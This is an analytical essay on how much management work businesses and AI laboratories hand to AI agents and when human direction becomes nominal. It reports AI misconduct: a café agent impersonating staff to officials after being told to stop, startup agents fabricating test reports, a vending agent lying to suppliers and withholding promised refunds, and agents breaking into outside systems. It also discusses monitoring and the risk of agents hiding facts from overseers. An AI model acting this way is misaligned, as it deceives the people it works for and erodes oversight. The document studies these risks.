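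In August, Luna, an AI store manager, fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy but forgotten it, and that someone had to remind it of the policy before it fired the worker.

### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month as the shop, with an agent called Mona that ran on Google's Gemini. Mona started with just over $21,000. It signed contracts for electricity and internet, got permits for food service and outdoor seating, advertised for baristas and opened accounts with wholesalers, according to Sábado's *Café experimental sueco tem baristas humanos*. The baristas made and served the coffee.

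The café took in 44,000 kronor in its first two weeks, or about $330 a day, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. By then Mona had also impersonated two employees in emails to city officials, and it did so again after being told to stop. Within about a month of opening, less than $5,000 of the budget was left, although much of the money had gone toward setup.

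Many of Mona's mistakes came from a lack of knowledge about the café. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted in Willison (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested using the high-speed oven until the staff warned that the eggs would probably explode. It bought 22.5 kilos of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. It also sent the police a sketch it had made of the outdoor tables without ever having seen the street, and the police sent it back. A barista told the news agency AFP about messages at night, forgotten holidays and paying for things out of pocket, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. Andon Labs said it would have stepped in if there had been a problem with pay.

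Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objects that the police and suppliers never agreed to take part. Mona often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to undo its own orders. He wants a person to approve any action that affects outsiders. That would prevent some of these problems but also make the café a weaker test of an AI manager.

Mona's most expensive decision may have been to stop ordering fresh food, which it did over the summer because unsold pastries were going to waste. Andon Labs later moved it to a newer OpenAI model, but in November the only food on sale was a wrapped chocolate ball, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026). Lunch customers asked for food and left. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café now makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days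 the fees for running Mona's model match or exceed the café's revenue.

Suppose a café buys 20 pastries at $1.50 each, sells 14 for $4 each and throws away six. It wastes $9 but still makes $26. If it orders none, it wastes nothing but loses the $26 and the sales of coffee that people would have bought with their pastries. The wholesaler's purchasing agent has a similar incentive at stage 3. Its target is to leave no more than 2% of orders incomplete, which it could meet by dropping every product that tends to run out.

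### A startup with almost no human staff

In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a small software startup, and gave nearly all its jobs, including chief executive, to AI agents. The agents could email, phone and message him and each other. He described the results in Wired and on his podcast, *Shell Game*.

The main problem was the agents' false progress reports. The technology chief phoned Ratliff to say that user testing had gone well and that the app was much faster on phones, but nobody had done any testing. The agents also kept written summaries of what they had said, so an agent could store a false claim in its memory and later recall it as fact. When Ratliff joked in the company chat that talk of weekend hikes sounded like a staff retreat, the agents exchanged more than 150 messages planning one, which used up the credit he had bought to run them. They also mismanaged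 a human intern.

The company did build a working app, which browses the internet for people who are procrastinating. The agents were more productive when Ratliff gave them a specific task and limited how long they could talk. He was therefore doing much of the managing, and he could catch false reports because the company was small enough for him to check. The owner of a larger company might not learn that nobody had tested the product until customers complained.

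### Skyfall AI's three businesses

In July 2026, Skyfall AI planned to double one company's revenue in six months. In a press release on November 9, it claimed that its system, Steve, was running three small online businesses that Skyfall AI had bought. It reported that monthly revenue at the first had grown 2.3-fold over the last quarter, and that revenue at the second had stabilized after falling for five years. Steve had taken over the third only a week earlier.

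Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that the second business's revenue was still 3% below its level when Skyfall bought it. Another business has met the July target early. Both results are based on Skyfall's own numbers.

No independent results are known. Skyfall hasn't named the businesses and planned to hide their identities on its public dashboards, so their customers and competitors can't check the claims. The release doesn't include starting revenue, profit or advertising costs. A business that grows 2.3-fold might only have gone from $1,000 a month to $2,300, which a single new customer could explain. Steve had run the first two businesses for "over two months", possibly less than the full quarter, so part of the quarter's growth may have come before it took over.

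A human owner still sets the direction and makes the critical decisions. A set of rules determines whether Steve may go ahead with an action, must tell the owner, must ask first or must not act. In Skyfall's example, Steve could issue refunds of up to $30 by itself. This limit works like the $20,000 limit on orders at the wholesaler's stage 2, so the arrangement described in the release is less autonomous than its promise to run more startups "100% autonomously".

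Steve did show one ability that a stage 3 company would need, which is reorganizing itself to fix a problem. During a website update, two of its agents kept passing a job back and forth because neither took responsibility for it. Steve solved this by changing its own rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes.

### Scores in controlled tests

A café can fail because of its location or the weather, whoever manages it. In a simulation, researchers can run the same business many times and compare how AI systems and people perform.

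Andon Labs' Vending-Bench simulates a vending machine business that starts with $500 and pays a daily fee. TheAgentCompany, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives agents 175 office tasks at an imaginary software company. The Remote Labor Index, by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design and video. In a 2024 study, University of Cambridge researchers had GPT-4o and 344 people (students and bank executives) play the chief executive of a simulated car company.

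| Test | Model and date | Result | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, February 2025 | $2,218 on average | $844 for one person |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | $8,018 after a simulated year | About $63,000 for a good strategy, by Andon Labs' estimate |
| TheAgentCompany | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | 30% of tasks completed | None |
| Remote Labor Index | Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% of projects done to a professional standard | Freelancers had completed all of them |
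| Cambridge simulation | GPT-4o, 2024 | Ahead on most measures, including profit | The simulated board fired it sooner than the best students |

Stronger models have come out since each of these tests, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026. The two versions of Vending-Bench also have different rules, so comparing their results doesn't measure progress from one year to the next.

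A high score doesn't always mean good management. In a vending simulation that Sábado describes, a Claude agent promised customers refunds that it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices. Both tactics raise the final balance. A real shop that did this would lose customers and perhaps end up in court, but a simulation that stops after a year may end before these consequences reduce the agent's balance.

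The Cambridge researchers found that GPT-4o did well until a shock such as a pandemic hit the market. Skyfall reports a similar result from its Morpheus test of much newer models. GPT-5.5 and Gemini models performed well in stable conditions but worse once a rival launched a product or customers changed their habits, according to Clubic's *Ces anciens de Microsoft vont racheter une société*. Skyfall sells a remedy for that weakness, so an outside group should repeat the test. In Skyfall's earlier theme park simulator, people ran a park several times better than the leading AI agents of late 2025.

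### Which failures have better models reduced?

AI agents sell below cost, invent discounts and fall for crude tricks less often than they used to. Fortune (2026) reports that a later agent rejected the kind of forged letter that had fooled an earlier one, Seymour Cash. According to Clubic, Andon Labs was calling the vending operation "almost boring" by mid-2026.

Better models account for only part of the improvement between the two phases of Project Vend. Anthropic also added tools, rewrote the instructions and required price checks, and its employees had grown tired of pestering Claudius for discounts. To separate these causes, Anthropic would have to run the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old ones, and it hasn't published such a test.

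Other problems have persisted through several changes of model. Claudius forgot that it had abolished discounts, and more than a year later Luna forgot its own policy. The agents still have little information about a place beyond what people tell them, and one bought eggs for a café that had no stove. Better cameras and records might help, but someone has to notice that the agent is missing information.

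Dishonesty may be harder to fix, because a more capable agent can also lie more convincingly. HurumoAI's technology chief made up tests, a lie that was easy to check, but Mona sent emails in its employees' names to officials who had no reason to doubt them.

The trials also haven't shown that an agent can tell when a plan has failed. Mona could see its sales every day but still kept the display case empty for months. At stage 4, an executive needs this ability more than any other, and a company can't use a checklist to provide it.

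### Why a café is a poor test of a large company

Many cafés with human managers also lose money at first. Suppose 60% of new cafés lose money in their first six months under human managers, and 90% would under AI managers. A loss at one AI-run café would then be weak evidence that AI manages worse, because most cafés would lose money under either kind of manager. You would need around 30 cafés with each kind to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference.

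Andon Labs also pays the losses and doesn't mind them much. Its founders say they want to learn how much autonomy an AI system can responsibly have, not build a chain of AI-run shops. An ordinary owner would probably have ordered pastries by July or replaced the manager. Publicity also distorts the results. It brought in curious customers at first, and at Anthropic and the Wall Street Journal it attracted people who tried to make the shop fail.

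The founders say they monitor every interaction, which makes the trials look safer than an ordinary business run by AI would be. Nobody could do that at a company with thousands of orders a month, and some of Mona's impersonations might never come to light there. Emrah Karakaya, an economist at Stockholm's KTH university, warned in Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* that overlooked mistakes can harm people and the environment as well as the business. A wrong order at a hospital, for example, might do harm that ordering too many napkins does not.

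In some ways, though, a tiny business is harder for AI than a large one. If Mona cost $60 a day to run, that could use up everything the café earns from ten customers. The wholesaler spends about $164,000 a day on goods, so even 20 agents at that price would add less than 1% to its costs. A large company also has years of sales records and can pay specialists to check the agents' plans. Skyfall's businesses already had products and customers when it bought them, so Steve avoided the work that was hardest for Luna and Mona.

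The trials have also been too short to test an executive's largest decisions. Mona's mistake with the eggs was obvious within a day, but a bad three-year contract for cooking oil might not show up in the wholesaler's first two annual reports.

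## How much of their own work have AI laboratories handed to AI?

The companies that build the most capable AI models are a better guide to delegation in a large organization than a small café is. They can use new models before anyone else, and much of their work is programming, which is quick to check. They also have an unusual reason to delegate, because AI that helps with their research also helps build better AI. This incentive drives the plot of *AI 2027*. But most of the figures come from the laboratories themselves, which sell the models they describe.

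### Who writes the code

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Together, these figures suggest that Claude did a lot of extra work in addition to replacing human work. If an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and merges 800 now, and Claude writes 80% of them, the remaining 160 lines are still more than she used to write. Claude's share would have to exceed 87.5% before the human-written part fell below its old level. As an example of extra work, Anthropic cites over 800 fixes in April 2026 that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic concedes that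 the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

The share of code also doesn't show who decides what to build. An engineer who asks for a change, reads it and merges it is at stage 1, like the wholesaler's buyer, even if Claude types every line. But human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. An AI reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic tested it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that human engineers had missed and that caused past failures of the claude.ai website.

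### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure delegation more directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. For the first of these, Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes its main levels:

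| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | All the work |
| AL1 and AL2 | Less than at AL3 | Most of the work |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task | Direct it closely |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt | Supervise |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds a problem, decides what to do, then builds, tests and deploys the solution | Nothing |

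Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3, where people still direct the AI closely. Anthropic found no area of the work that had reached AL5.

Anthropic had its own models rate the work, using internal records such as Slack messages. The company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A model might give another model too much credit. The records may also omit human work. If a researcher plans an experiment over lunch, for example, Slack may contain only Claude's results. If the models overstated AI's share equally in February and August, the rise would still be real, but the true share in August could be well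 below 26%.

Judging by its oversight figures, Anthropic has handed AI more of the checking than of the research. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that an automated monitor checks every action before the agent takes it, and that it blocked about one in 47,000. Anthropic analyzed more than a billion decisions that month, so the monitor blocked at least 21,000.

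A second system reviews the agents' work afterward. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Anthropic says the system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people see roughly one in every one to two million this way. Engineers also look at their own agents' work, so people see far more than 50 transcripts a week in total. But AI already does most of the checking for dangerous behavior, as at stage 3. The low rate of blocked actions doesn't by itself show that the agents behave well.

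### Running experiments and choosing them

Anthropic tests each new model by having it rewrite a small AI training program to run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. People set the goal and rules in advance, so the test measures how well a model carries out an experiment, not whether it would have chosen a useful one.

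A second project gave the agents more freedom. Anthropic had them study how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and measured how much they narrowed the gap between a poor result and an ideal one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. The agents' computing cost roughly $18,000, or about $22 an hour. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

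Agents have done worse without a score to aim at. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two failures are weak evidence, since agents that succeeded a third of the time would still fail twice in a row 44% of the time. But the outcome fits the pattern in Anthropic's projects, where agents do best when someone has already decided what counts as success.

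OpenAI reported similar limits. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct it and set the research priorities. On tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes had needed human intervention. That figure excludes failures, so the agents must have completed without help fewer than half of the tasks they attempted.

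Early signs suggest that AI is also getting better at choosing what to try next. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked Claude models what they would have done. The best model in November 2025 beat the human's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human chose badly, and another copy of Claude judged the answers, this doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers. The improvement between models is more informative, since both were tested on the same moments.

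### Is Anthropic making progress faster?

If AI were doing a large and useful share of Anthropic's research, the company should be improving its models faster. Anthropic has set a threshold for this, the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in its August 2026 risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached that point. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.)

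In February, Anthropic argued in a report that the risk from automated research was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed this argument in May and concluded that the report didn't adequately support it (METR, 2026). The argument relied partly on a small staff survey and didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research itself.

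Anthropic then gave METR 11 weeks of access to internal data and about 15 interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is less reassuring than the August statement. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the findings at length. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

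METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's speedup to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace.

Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and because one person's speed differs from the company's overall pace. For example, if a project takes five weeks of human work and five weeks of waiting for computers, making the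 human work 12 times faster still leaves about 5.4 weeks, so the pace doesn't quite double.

Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the gain it was observing, which an analyst at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, took to mean that researchers would have to work roughly 40 times faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at around five times. If METR is right about the doubling and its cause, Anthropic's estimate was much too high, since even Anthropic's own staff don't claim to work 40 times faster.

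METR's estimate relies heavily on benchmarks, which favor tasks with easily checked answers, so it may exaggerate the improvement in harder research. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. The larger problem is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said the details could show other developers how to go faster. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

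The August statement and METR's finding may both be right, since they describe different months and METR included unreleased models. But the August statement is no longer good evidence that Anthropic's pace hasn't doubled. A doubled pace also wouldn't show that AI is running the research, because a company could double its pace without leaving stage 1. Staff told METR that most of the speedup came from AI assisting people, not from AI working fully by itself.

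### Where the laboratories stand on the five stages

The evidence is mostly from Anthropic, and the stages below are a judgment from what it and OpenAI have published:

| Function | What AI does | What people do | Approximate stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Writes most of it and helps review it | Set the goals and review changes | Between 1 and 2 |
| Experiments | Runs well-specified ones; leads some larger tasks | Choose the question and judge the result | Between 1 and 2 |
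| Coordinating and monitoring agents | Hands work to other agents and screens their actions | Handle a small number of exceptions | Parts of 3 |
| Research direction | Suggests next steps | Choose the problems | 1 |
| Budgets | No known authority | Divide the money and computing power | 1 at most |
| Release decisions | Helps test the models | Decide whether to release them | 1 |

The coding and experiment rows fall short of stage 2 because engineers are still involved, although their work increasingly resembles a manager's. The third row is the furthest along. A company could easily overlook this shift because nobody's job title changes when an agent starts giving work to other agents.

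People would lose the most by delegating the work in the last two rows. Anthropic publishes some information about how it divides its computing power. In one week of July 2026, about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development went to safety work, or about 12% of the part that AI agents used. These shares don't show whose analysis the executives relied on when they divided the computing power.

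The strongest evidence that people still control training and releases is that they stopped some of both in 2026. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training. In September OpenAI announced a wider pause that also covered tool use by its most capable models, and it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. These decisions followed incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems or went beyond what they were allowed to do.

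The managers' decisions changed what these companies did, so human direction was real. The companies also lost time against their competitors by pausing, which makes the pauses more convincing than a written promise to stop if necessary. But an executive can halt a training run without understanding what the agents in it are doing, just as the wholesaler's head of operations can halt all purchasing at stage 3 without having read an order.

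A training pause also only partly tests how much a laboratory depends on AI, because staff can keep using AI for everything else. OpenAI's restriction on tool use is a better test because it limited the work agents could do, though researchers could presumably fall back on weaker models. A stricter test would have one research team work without any agents for a month and measure how much it got done.

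### What outsiders would need to see

Anthropic has invited other laboratories to publish the same index. Campbell (2026) writes in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that other companies could reproduce it and have outsiders validate the results. Validation need not be expensive. By rating a random sample of 400 tasks without seeing the AI's ratings, independent reviewers could estimate the share of tasks Claude leads, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators who could do this, though they would also need to interview staff about decisions that left no written record.

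In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's results on a measure he wants other developers to adopt. The error score (the logarithm of perplexity) fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. Outsiders could use such figures to notice that a laboratory is speeding up, but not to tell whether people or AI did the work.

Other records would reveal more about delegation. If a laboratory's spending shifts from salaries to computing power, AI may be replacing researchers, although larger training runs would cause the same shift. Records of how researchers spend their time would help distinguish the two. Counts of how often agents evaded their controls would show whether the monitoring works, provided that somebody other than the monitor also looks for evasions. A log of the experiments that AI proposed, with the number that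 people changed or rejected, would show whether researchers still choose the direction of the work.

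## At which stage does human direction become nominal?

The executives who paused training at AI laboratories in 2026 showed that they could stop the work, but stopping work is only part of directing it. Four questions give a fuller picture of whether people still direct an organization:

1. Can they find out what is happening without relying on the AI system?
2. Do they have time to judge what they find out?
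3. Does anything change when they object?
4. Could the organization work without the AI system?

Human direction is nominal when people's decisions, including their objections, change nothing. Executives who know only what the AI system tells them, or who have no time to look further, will rarely find a reason to object. If the company can't run without the system, they may also back down whenever the alternative is to switch it off.

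The answers for the wholesaler's purchasing might look like this:

| Stage | Information without the AI | Time to judge | Effect of objections | Working without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good: the buyer talks to customers | Enough for every order | The buyer changes the order | Yes, more slowly |
| 2 | Some: managers still hear from customers and suppliers | Enough for large orders and a sample of the rest | Managers can change the orders they read | Only after hiring buyers, whom the managers could train |
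| 3 | Little, unless executives look beyond the monthly summary | Enough for results, but not for orders | Executives can change the budget or stop the work | Not for months |
| 4 | Little, unless the board pays for it | Enough for a few large plans | The board can refuse a plan, but has no plan of its own | Not for months |
| 5 | Profits, lawsuits and news reports | Nothing arrives for approval | Owners can sell, close the company or dismiss the system | No |

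The answers don't all get worse from one stage to the next. Time for human review is scarcest at stages 2 and 3, when AI agents make thousands of small decisions. At stage 4, the executives have only a few large plans to read. If the AI system submits twelve a year, all eight executives could spend two full days on each and use about a tenth of their working time. But they have nothing to compare a plan with, because the system that wrote it also supplies its figures and the analysis of those figures.

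A company can also fail these tests at stage 1. Cigna's doctors officially decided its insurance claims, but a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim exercises little judgment.

### Why a sensible executive checks less

Human direction can become nominal even when no one is lazy. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a principal, who has formal authority, and an agent, who looks for projects on her behalf. The two might be a board and its management, or a chief executive and a division manager.

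In the model, several possible projects look alike at first. At least one would be a disaster, so choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. The principal learns which project is best for her with probability E, and the agent learns which is best for him with probability e. If she knows, she picks her favorite. If only he knows, which happens with probability (1 − E)e, she approves whatever he suggests because it is probably better than doing nothing. He then has real authority, even though she could have refused.

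Her favorite project is worth B to her, and his favorite is worth αB to her on average, so α measures how far their interests agree. Checking costs her g(E). Her expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

and she does best by checking until a little more would cost as much as it gains:

(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

The left side is her gain from knowing, B minus the αeB she could expect from trusting the agent. So her own checking is worth less the better informed the agent is and the more his interests agree with hers.

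For example, let B = 1, g(E) = E²/2 and α = 0.9, and replace an agent who is informed half the time with one who is informed 95% of the time:

| | e = 0.5 | e = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's chance of being informed, E | 0.55 | 0.145 |
| Agent's real authority, (1 − E)e | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| Principal's payoff | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Principal's payoff if α is really 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

She has the same formal rights in both columns. After the change, she checks about a quarter as much and is better off as a result, so she has no reason to regret it.

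In the last row, she still believes that α is 0.9 and checks accordingly, but the agent's favorite projects suit her much less than she thinks. The better-informed agent now leaves her worse off than the poorly informed one. She is also less likely to discover the problem, because she checks less.

The example simplifies the model by raising e from outside. In the paper, the agent chooses how hard to look, and he makes less effort if he expects his superior to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole therefore conclude that a company should give managers more subordinates than they can comfortably watch, as a promise not to interfere too much. This reason probably doesn't apply to AI agents, which would presumably work just as hard on a plan that an executive might reject. A company could then check them more closely than it would check people, but it would still gain less from checking as the agents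 improved.

If the burden of checking depends on the total amount a principal does, supervising more agents lowers her chance of being informed about each one. For the principal in the right-hand column, that chance falls to about 3% when she supervises five such agents.

The model also covers what the agent tells her. If he knows something that would make her own investigation easier, he shares it only when the value to him of her favorite project, as a fraction of the value of his own, is greater than e, the probability that he is informed. If that fraction is 0.9, an agent who is informed half the time will share what he knows, but one who is informed 95% of the time will keep quiet because he is likely to get his own way. An AI system trained to report honestly might have no such motive, but one trained to get its plans approved could learn to leave out the facts that lead to refusals.

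### How to tell who is deciding

An executive who lets a plan pass may still be in charge. Aghion and Tirole distinguish rubber-stamping from deliberate restraint, in which a superior knows she would have chosen differently but overrules her subordinates only on important matters. The wholesaler's head of operations is showing restraint if she sees that the AI system has picked a slightly expensive napkin supplier and lets the choice stand. She is rubber-stamping if she can't tell whether the supplier is expensive.

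A board that approves every plan may have stopped reading them, or it may be so strict that the AI system proposes only what the board wants. Counting refusals doesn't settle which is happening, since subordinates stop proposing plans they know will be rejected. Knowing how often the board changes a plan before the vote would help.

Aghion and Tirole also suggest finding out whom people try to win over. If oil suppliers stop taking the head of operations to lunch and start rewriting their offers to suit the AI agents, they have probably noticed that the agents make the decisions.

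### How many decisions can eight people read?

If each of the wholesaler's 160 frontline staff makes 50 small decisions a day, the company makes 8,000 a day. At stage 2, AI agents make all of these decisions and the 32 middle managers check them. If the managers did nothing else for eight hours, they would have 1.9 minutes for each decision. At stage 3, the eight executives would have 29 seconds. AI agents can also compare more suppliers and adjust orders more often than people could, so the number of decisions might rise tenfold. The executives would then have less than three seconds for each.

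In 29 seconds a person could notice an extra zero on an order but couldn't find out that a hotel was closing its kitchen. These checks would also leave nobody with time to run the company.

Executives who check only a sample of decisions can take weeks to find a recurring error. If they share a random sample of 80 decisions a day and spend five minutes on each decision, the work takes each executive 50 minutes a day. Suppose the agents make one kind of error once in 1,000 decisions, or about eight times a day. The chance that a day's sample contains at least one is only about 8%. Over a month of 20 working days it rises to about 80%, by which time the agents have made about 160 such errors. If reviewers recognize only half of the errors they look at, the chance of catching at least one in a month is about 55%.

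Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms, and concluded that people can't do the oversight the policies ask of them. The policies then create a false sense of security and let agencies and software vendors avoid responsibility for harm the algorithms cause. More recently, Green pointed out in the Financial Times that overseers have many cases and tight schedules (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Requiring them to approve each decision doesn't give them more time to review it.

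### Code review at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of doubling their completed code changes within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers there and 196,212 changes they proposed between January 2024 and April 2026. The company reached the target in the tenth month.

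By then the total number of proposed changes had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The reviews changed as follows:

| Share of proposed changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment on it | About 39% | About 21% |
| An AI system reviewed it | About 19% | About 84% |

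The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. So people seem to have done as much careful reviewing as before, but on a smaller share of the work. If the percentages and the totals refer to the same periods, the number of changes with a human comment grew by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

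The company measured success by the number of completed changes, which didn't reflect any of this. Late in the study, it also began letting AI review and approve some changes automatically.

Code quality didn't obviously decline. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and in the weeks after an AI-written change they were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature. Perhaps human reviewers had never caught much, or the AI reviews are just as good. But some defects take years to show, and He and colleagues say they can't rule out a decline in quality. They also studied only one company, which was keen on AI and didn't limit spending on it.

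The number of human comments is weaker evidence of who is in charge than what happened after them. AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones but didn't go through more rounds of revision. Other evidence is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code. It also cites a study in which many AI-written changes got no review and people often steered the AI agent without independently checking its code.

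Some companies have dropped human code review on purpose. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the instructions that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." People there may still decide what the software should do and test whether it does it, in which case they have knowingly given up control of the code but kept control of the product. Developers elsewhere report fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews, so their companies may believe that people are checking code when they aren't.

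### Does control end with the middle managers?

Human direction may become nominal at stage 3, because middle managers are the last people who see the work firsthand. IMD argues that they see the gap between what executives intended and how a policy affects employees and customers. If they say nothing, the company can't respond to it.

Human managers can also slant their reports, and an AI system may well report more accurately than any one of them, but the company loses a second opinion. Suppose each of the wholesaler's two purchasing managers has a 60% chance of noticing that a supplier is cheating, independently of the other. The chance that at least one of them notices is then 84%. An AI system that notices 80% of the time is better than either manager alone but slightly worse than the two together, and nobody else is in a position to catch what it misses.

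Companies have long directed people whose work they didn't watch. According to an account that Aghion and Tirole cite, General Electric's headquarters in the 1980s paid little attention to its mature businesses and ran them through budgets and bonuses. It still directed them, because it set their budgets and could judge their results. It was much more involved in aerospace and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure.

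The head of operations can do the same at stage 3 if her information is reliable. She has told the coordinating agent to leave no more than 2% of orders incomplete. If she phones ten customers a week, she can learn whether their deliveries are arriving and whether they have stopped asking for products that the agent dropped. The calls wouldn't show her every bad order, but she could notice if the target itself was causing trouble. She can therefore keep control of the goals even after she loses control of individual orders, unless she relies only on the agent's monthly summary.

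### Or when the board stops checking in?

Andrew Critch, who wrote the Production Web stories, places the loss of control at what would be stage 4. In the comments on his essay, he described how it might happen at a company whose AI chief executive mostly does what the board wants.

At first the AI system meets the board regularly, and the directors correct it when its plans drift from what they intended. Then they notice that these meetings slow the company down. If the board meets monthly, the system waits two weeks on average for an answer, while competitors change their prices every day. So the board tells the system to act without checking in. The system may warn that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well, and in Critch's telling the board replies, "Do it anyway; done is better than perfect."

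The AI system in this story never disobeys. It drifts away from what the board wants because the board told it to stop asking.

Paul Christiano called such a system misaligned, but another participant suspected that he and Critch were imagining different check-ins. A system that a small team can correct in a couple of days is only slightly off course, and competition is a plausible reason to skip the check-in. But if correcting the system takes much of the effort that went into training it, something was badly wrong with it from the start. Which case is more realistic may change as AI systems become more capable and their plans harder to follow.

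Aghion and Tirole's model supports Critch on the effect of haste. The sooner a project will be out of date, the less time the principal spends investigating before she approves it. Aghion and Tirole also note that directors who wait for the annual report before looking into the company usually have to accept the report. The wholesaler's board would therefore have to start its own inquiries before the AI system's plan arrived. It should be especially careful with plans that arrive late, since a subordinate can gain by leaving the board little time to object to a plan it would dislike.

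The weak point in Critch's answer is that human direction, though clearly nominal once check-ins stop, may become nominal while they continue. A board that meets the AI system every month but knows only what the system tells it can approve a harmful plan as easily as a board that never meets. Directors also have a legal duty to supervise, which may keep the meetings going after they have stopped making a difference.

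### Are owners in charge while they can dismiss the AI?

A third answer is that people remain in charge as long as the owners can dismiss the AI system. If a family owns the wholesaler and can replace its system tomorrow, the family can still make a decision that would change what the company does.

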